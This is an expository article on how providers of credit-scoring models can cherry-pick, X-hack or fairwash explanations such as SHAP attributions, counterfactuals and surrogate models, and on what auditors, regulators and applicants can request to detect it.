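Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 specifications, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance of the number, how the prompt presented it and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

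For Alice's refusal, suppose that an analyst combines three methods with four references, two ways of grouping the features and two versions of the output (the probability of default and its log-odds). That makes 48 specifications:

| Reference | Specifications in which income ranks first |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 11 of 12 |
| Accepted applicants | 12 of 12 |
| Refused applicants | 1 of 12 |
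| Zero for every feature | 6 of 12 |

Income ranks first in 30 of the 48 specifications, or 63%. This share depends on which specifications the analyst included, so it is not the probability that income was the main reason. If she had left out the refused applicants, it would be 81%. The rows are more useful than the total because they show that the answer depends mostly on the comparison group, so she should report each row separately.

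The analyst should fix the list of specifications in advance, as she would a single method, because someone who wants to bury an awkward result can add dozens of specifications that are unlikely to show it. She should include only methods that passed her trials, and average over random seeds first so that reruns don't count as separate specifications. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole multiverse together with the rule for summarising it. A single main test is still better when the bank needs one answer.

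### What reporting checklists leave out

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey has ten items for studies that use attributions:

| Items | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature; the reference |
| 4–7 | What "absent" means; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties that hold; sample sizes, seeds and uncertainty |
| 8–10 | A sanity check, such as random weights; a faithfulness metric and a stability metric; known failures that may apply |

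A complete report can fit in one paragraph, as in one example for a credit model with 14 features. It includes the number of reference samples (1,000), the infidelity (0.012), and a warning that SHAP may understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71.

However, no item requires the analyst to report which other methods she ran or when she chose this one. She could run six, report the one she liked best and still fill in all ten items truthfully. She needs only "at least one" sanity check and at least one metric of each kind, so she could also choose the most flattering ones. Even the credit example gives no stability score, although the ninth item requires one. The checklist covers only attributions, so an auditor who uses probes or circuits needs a different checklist.

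In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a broader reporting form for evaluations of AI systems. Auditors would justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. These details matter for explanations too. An auditor without access to a model's weights can't run Integrated Gradients or a probe, and a company that can choose its auditor can pick one whose methods are likely to produce a favorable explanation.

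Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 for each part of the form. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find it hard to verify what auditors disclose. Their questions are also about the people and the process, so auditors can complete the form without providing a dated plan or disclosing analyses they ran and left out.

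An auditor can fill both gaps by reporting the date and location of her plan, the number of methods, settings and metrics she ran (including those she dropped), and every departure from the plan.

### Objections to fixing the analysis

Researchers worry that a plan will stop them from following up surprises. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* found that 54% of psychologists who had never pre-registered a study were concerned about low flexibility. Interpretability depends heavily on exploration, since nobody knows in advance what a large network has learned. But a plan restricts only what the analyst may call a confirmed result. If she notices something odd in the locked cases, she can report it as exploratory and test it on new ones. In the same survey, about 17% of those who had pre-registered a study reported that departing from the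 plan had made the study less credible, or that they had felt bound to follow the plan exactly. This problem is more serious, because researchers who expect readers to penalize an open departure have a reason to hide it.

Plans can also be too vague to restrict anything. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials and found that 13% had registered no clear primary outcome. Claesen and colleagues excluded seven of 38 psychology plans for lacking basic details, and six of the seven didn't specify a statistical analysis. "We will use SHAP to see whether gender matters" would be just as vague. The auditor can test her plan by giving a colleague several invented sets of results and asking which answer each one supports. If the colleague hesitates, the plan needs more detail.

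Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the analysis, and some researchers think that is enough. Vaccaro objects that it makes only the final version reproducible and gives no information about earlier ones.

The hardest problem is that someone can run the whole analysis privately and then register the version that worked. In the clinical comparison, the dates show that 16% of the trials registered only after they had finished, but a private run leaves no date. Testing on fresh cases helps if the private result was luck, because luck is unlikely to repeat. *Natural Ungrokking* sets aside three training runs for such a check, none of which its researchers have ever evaluated. Fresh cases don't help if the analyst has found a specification that biases the result in the same direction every time. If comparing applicants with other refused applicants almost always lowers income's rank, it will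 do so for next month's applications too, and the bank could register that comparison properly and still get the answer it wanted. To prevent this, someone other than the bank has to choose the specification, or at least see the log of what the bank tried.

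## Checking an explanation that someone else selected

Alice receives one explanation from the bank and can't see any others the bank found. An outside auditor may see much more, but still depends on what the bank discloses. Both need to know whether the bank reported the explanation that its rule selected, and whether it chose the rule before or after seeing the results.

### When an explanation counts as cherry-picked

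Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. A set of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ together produce the candidate explanations for an applicant $x$:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{\, A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

A utility function $u$ scores each candidate, for example by how few features it changes. Sorting the candidates by score, with a fixed rule for ties, gives each one a rank. The reported explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if

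$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

The models, methods and utility in this definition are the ones the provider actually used, even if it claims otherwise. A randomized method counts as a separate method for each seed, so every rerun adds a candidate. The definition is also stricter than the informal one because motive doesn't matter, so an analyst who reports the second-ranked candidate by mistake has still cherry-picked.

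In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. There are five changes that would have got her accepted:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| $e_2$ | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
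| $e_4$ | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| $e_5$ | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change as few features as possible, $e_1$ ranks first, and it shows that gender matters. A provider that wants to hide this could break the rule and cherry-pick $e_3$, which does not change gender. (The paper's text has the provider choose $e_4$ here, but $e_4$ also changes gender.)

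But the provider can look at the table and then announce a different rule, such as the smallest distance from the applicant. It rescales income and age so that the values in the table run from 0 to 1, and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distances are then

$$d(e_1) = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044, \qquad d(e_3) = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

Now $e_3$ ranks first, and an auditor who checks it against the announced rule finds nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the provider leaves out part of the specification it used.

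Distance is a standard criterion, so the auditor can't dismiss it as unreasonable. But "the smallest distance" is not a complete rule until the provider states how it scaled the features, so she can ask for the scale. If the provider had divided by the ranges among all the bank's applicants, say €200,000 for income and 60 years for age, $e_1$ would have come first again.

### What auditors can detect with different access

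Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could catch this behaviour on a census dataset. In their scenario, Bob runs a program called DiCE with ten different seeds for each case. DiCE tries random changes until the prediction flips. Bob secretly avoids explanations that change sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor has the model, the code, all ten seeds and the rule Bob says he followed.

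When Bob claims to report the nearest candidate, she catches him within ten cases, because some of his explanations are further away than others in the same set. If he instead claims to report the candidate with the fewest changes, she finds no discrepancy in the first ten cases, and in the first 100 she finds 8 where his explanation has more changes than another candidate. Candidates often tie on the number of changes, so Bob can usually find one that avoids the three features and has equally few changes.

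If the true rate of discrepancies is 8%, a random sample of ten cases has a probability of $0.92^{10} = 0.43$ of containing none. The auditor needs 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. She should be wary of rules that produce many ties, since each tie gives the provider a free choice.

Detection is harder if she has the code but not the seeds. She can't reconstruct the candidates Bob chose from, so she can only check whether his explanations look like the method's usual output. To test this check, the researchers varied the seeds of the model and of the search, and ran each version on the same 500 cases with and without the sensitive features. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the search without the sensitive features needed fewer changes per explanation on average. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and a shorter list of features can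 lead it to a good one sooner.

The restriction made no improvement in the other 75 pairs, so its effect tends to be detectable. An auditor would probably notice it if she could run the method many times with and without the restriction. But she has only one set of explanations from Bob, and a slightly high average could equally come from an unlucky seed. The results also varied more between versions of DiCE than between seeds of one version.

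Sometimes people have only the explanations to check, for instance when refused applicants compare their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable if the provider could have used any model, method and utility. Limiting the possible models can make some lies detectable. Suppose a bank says that its model is linear, but in its letters it tells women that a higher income would have got them accepted and tells men that a lower income would have. In a linear model, raising income moves the score in the same direction for everyone, so the letters can't all be true of the model the bank described.

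### Why reproducing a result is not enough

Suppose the bank tried three methods with five settings and ten seeds each, and reported one of the 150 results. It gives the auditor the code, the settings and the seed. She reruns the analysis and gets the same explanation, as she would have for any of the other 149. Since the rerun would succeed whether the bank ran one analysis or 150, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her opinion about whether the bank selected the result shouldn't change. The rerun only rules out that the bank made up the explanation or edited it by hand.

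She can also prove that the bank broke its stated rule by finding one better candidate under that rule, but to prove that the bank followed it, she would have to check every candidate. A method with a random element can keep producing new ones. Even a complete check would leave out any methods the bank tried and never mentioned.

Rerunning the analysis with new seeds is more informative. If 2 of 100 new runs give the reported explanation and 70 give an explanation that changes gender, the reported explanation is unrepresentative, regardless of why the bank chose it.

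Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices is better than looking for signs of abuse afterwards. They want a policy to fix the seeds, and they want providers to state the search budget in steps, since a time limit gives different results on different computers. They also want each industry to agree on one specification. A shared specification would stop banks from choosing a rule to suit a result, but a bad one would affect every bank's customers.

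### Searching for a model with the desired explanation

A provider that can choose the model as well as the explanation has even more freedom. X-hacking is the search for an accurate model with a desired explanation, and Sharma and colleagues tested how easily it succeeds. On each of 23 public datasets, they trained an ordinary random forest and noted which feature had the highest SHAP importance. They then searched for a model that was at least as accurate but did not have that feature in its top three. A directed search found one within an hour for 15 of the datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

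They also tried to make each of the four most important features in every dataset look as unimportant as possible. They found no acceptable model that did this for 20 of these 92 features and count those as resistant, though a longer search might have succeeded.

The direction of an effect can change too. On a heart-disease dataset, some models that were more accurate than the random forest predicted a lower risk for tall people, while others predicted a higher risk or showed no clear trend. An analyst could publish whichever result she liked and truthfully say that her model was more accurate than a standard one.

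These results depend on a fairly low bar for accuracy, because a random forest with default settings may be much less accurate than the best model available. The comparison can also mislead when the random forest is the unusual model. In about a third of the datasets, almost every model that beat the random forest left the forest's top feature out of its own top three, so an analyst who reported one of those models would have given readers the more typical explanation. The search is most misleading when only a few accurate models give the explanation the analyst wants.

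Redundant features make X-hacking possible, as the two matching salary fields did in the earlier example. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse a feature's apparent effect without losing accuracy if other features carried the same information, but not if the feature had no substitute. Their conclusion that this kind of manipulation is impossible when all features are independent holds only if the accuracy requirement is strict. If the best model is 85% accurate and the bank only has to reach 80%, the bank can drop an independent feature that adds two percentage points. An auditor can estimate the risk by checking how well the other features predict the one in question.

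Sharma and colleagues show experimentally that this is easy to do, but they present no evidence that anyone has done it in practice.

### Comparing a reported value with other plausible analyses

To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues propose that an auditor with the raw data train many plausible models herself, calculate the same explanation for each, and see where the reported value falls. Suppose a bank reports that gender contributes very little to its model's scores. She trains 199 models, and gender contributes as little as that in only 3 of them. Counting the bank's model as one more draw, as in the test with randomised networks, gives

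$$p = \frac{3 + 1}{199 + 1} = 0.02$$

The bank's result is unusual, as we would expect if the bank had searched for it, but about 20 of every 1,000 honest reports would look just as unusual. If the bank really uses the model, the explanation may be perfectly faithful, and in that case the auditor should ask why the bank chose that model.

A result in the middle of the distribution doesn't rule out cherry-picking by the bank either. If gender contributed little in 60 of the 199 models, a bank that searched for such a model would find one quickly, and its result would look ordinary. The test therefore works best against people who want a rare result.

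It also depends on which models the auditor considers plausible. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the models she explores may not be representative. She should fix the list of models before she sees the bank's value, as in a multiverse analysis. Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing the steps in the provider's code with those in its report and with normal practice in the field, which would reveal an odd choice that the report omits.

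### When the provider and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a bank's refusal. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most useful explanation, so having several to choose from does no harm. In an adversarial setting, the bank knows that the customer may use the explanation against it. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model without lying or tampering with anything, and each choice may be defensible by itself.

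They also argue that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check that an explanation is related to the model at all, she has to be able to run the model. She can then test the model for discrimination directly, on applicants she chooses, and no longer needs the explanation. Access to the code and training data would let her confirm that the bank ran SHAP properly, but not that it used the correct reference.

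Looking at the explanations is a poor substitute for running the model. On a breast-cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

The argument is convincing for an examiner who can run the model and knows what to look for. If the model has hundreds of features, she may not know which ones to change, and attributions can help her choose which to test. But she can compute those herself, with a method and reference that she chose. Alice is in a weaker position because she can't run the model. A counterfactual at least gives her a claim she can hold the bank to. If she earns €10,000 more, works two more years and is still refused, either the explanation was wrong or something else has changed.

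Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give banks this discretion has to ban complex models for such decisions and require simple ones that people can read. They expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### How providers can exploit the choice, and some remedies

Besides rerunning a random method, a provider that leaves the model and data alone can switch to another method or change a method's settings, as Goethals and colleagues point out. Switching methods from one applicant to the next is the easiest to notice, because an attribution and a counterfactual look different. Changing a setting is much harder to notice. For example, DiCE lets the provider list the features that an explanation may change, so if sex is not on the list, no explanation will mention it.

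Hiding discrimination is only one possible motive. A manufacturer could choose the explanation that blames a crash on the driver instead of the car. An employer could tell an applicant that knowing a certain programming language would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a course in it. A lender could give useful advice only to the customers it wants, telling them to ask for a slightly smaller loan while telling others to double their income, even though the others had easier options too.

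An auditor can look for unequal advice of this kind by comparing the suggested changes across groups. A difference doesn't prove manipulation, because one group may be further from the threshold. To find out, she has to search for easier changes the lender could have suggested.

In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want the law to require providers to disclose their method and settings. They acknowledge that this would leave some room for manipulation. In the loan table, for example, a provider could disclose a rule that it chose after seeing the candidates. In the longer term, they want governments to decide which method suits each use, with a say for the people affected. They also want independent auditors to check compliance. A bank would find it much harder to adapt a government's rule to one applicant's results.

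A provider can also alter the model or data so that LIME and SHAP show nothing suspicious, or so that the model behaves fairly only during an audit.

### The limits of detecting fairwashing

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Most research on it concerns surrogates, simple models such as short rule lists that imitate a complex one. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced an algorithm that searches for rule lists that closely imitate a model but look fairer than the model is. The misleading rules for bail decisions that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students worked in much the same way.

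Checking such a surrogate on new people may not reveal that it is misleading. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a surrogate built to justify one group of decisions can also justify later ones. They propose measuring the risk by how widely unfairness varies among all the surrogates that imitate the model well, since a wider range gives the provider more room to choose one that looks fair.

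Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, prove that even an honest surrogate usually understates a model's unfairness. Suppose a bank's model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. An honest surrogate makes the same decision as the model for 90% of the people it accepts and 90% of those it refuses, in both groups. A fairwashed surrogate makes its mistakes selectively, by turning down more of the men whom the model accepts and accepting more of the women whom it refuses:

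| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | |
| Honest surrogate | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 90% |
| Fairwashed surrogate | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 86% |

The honest surrogate loses 4 points of the gap just by being imperfect. If $T$ is the share of the model's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and $F$ is the share of its refusals that the surrogate wrongly accepts, the loss is

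$$\text{gap} \times (1 + F - T) = 20 \times (1 + 0.1 - 0.9) = 4$$

The fairwashed surrogate still agrees with the model in 86% of cases, so overall agreement hardly reveals the fairwashing. Comparing errors by group does reveal it, because the surrogate accepts 80% of the men whom the model accepts but 95% of the women whom the model accepts. The researchers' detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much such error rates differ between groups and flags the surrogate when the difference exceeds a threshold.

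How much unfairness a provider can hide depends heavily on the detector's threshold. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, with a gap of 21.4 points, a provider that knew about the detector could still produce a surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could reach without triggering the detector was 10.7 points, so it could still hide half of the unfairness. A lower threshold would restrict the provider more, but the detector would eventually flag honest surrogates too.

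The detector covers only surrogates for yes-or-no decisions, and only gaps in acceptance rates between two groups, so it can't check a SHAP attribution or a counterfactual. It also needs the model's own decisions for a set of people. An auditor who has those decisions can compare the acceptance rates of men and women directly, as Bordt and colleagues would advise, and see the 20-point gap without a surrogate.

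The decisions a provider shows an auditor may themselves be false. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports a test that detected randomly altered decisions 80% of the time, but manipulation based on shifting scores only 57% of the time.

### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that whoever is responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a way that lets the person affected understand which of their data were used. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling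 and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, providing a mathematical formula is not enough. The Court also indicated that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court offered as one acceptable option but did not require.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that have significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right covers decisions in which a person was involved, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machine.

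The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some parts, but not Article 86. However, the amended *Article 113* delays the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on that classification, it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on the article before then.

In the United States, the duty to give principal reasons for refusing credit comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. It also says that lenders may use various methods to select the reasons, and gives two examples. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed,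 or with the average among all applicants. These can produce different reasons:

| | Income | Credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 35 | 36 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 40 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 6 on her credit record, so income ranks first. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on income and 10 on her credit record, so her credit record ranks first. The commentary accepts both methods.

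These laws give people grounds to challenge an explanation that misdescribes the decision, but none of them specifies the explanation method, the reference or the rule for choosing among several true explanations. Bob's explanation to Alice was true, so any challenge would have to be about what he left out. The American ban on leaving out a principal reason comes closest to covering such an omission, but the lender chooses the calculation that determines which reasons are principal.

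### What to request

An auditor's access determines what she can check. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets her run the model and see its outputs, from white-box access to its weights and activations. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The bank's abandoned analyses would be in its internal records, so she needs outside-the-box access to find them. A company worried about secrecy can let auditors run any analysis on the model without letting them copy it.

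| Request | What the answer can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run the model on chosen inputs | Whether changing only gender changes a decision | Whether this model made the real decisions |
| A random sample of past decisions and their inputs | Whether the supplied model reproduces those decisions | Whether the bank altered the records |
| The full specification, with the ranking rule, scaling, ties and seeds | Whether the reported explanation is the one the stated rule selects | When the bank chose the rule |
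| A dated plan, stored by a third party | That the rule is older than the registered analysis | Whether the bank had already tried it in private |
| A log of every method, setting and model tried | That the bank made at least this many attempts | Whether the log is complete |
| Reruns with new seeds and other reasonable references | Whether the reported explanation is typical | Why the bank reported an unusual one |
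| Explanations for at least 36 cases that the auditor draws at random | With 95% probability, a breach of the stated rule that is detectable in 8% of cases | Rarer breaches, and rules chosen afterwards |
| The accuracy and explanations of models the bank rejected | Whether the chosen model's explanation is unusual among them | Whether the bank chose the model for its explanation |
| For a surrogate, its errors in each group | Whether it misrepresents one group more than another | Distortions too small to tell from honest error |
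| A signed answer to "Did any analysis show that gender affected this decision?" | What the bank is prepared to state on the record | Whether the answer is true |

If the auditor can make only one request, she should ask to run the model, because she can then test whether it relies on gender without depending on any explanation from the bank. To check a log, she can compare it with the dates in the bank's code history and with the bank's computing bills. If the log lists six runs but the bank paid for several hundred, the log is probably incomplete.

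Alice can't do any of this, but she can ask the last question herself. If she had asked it, Bob would have had to tell her about gender, refuse to answer or lie.
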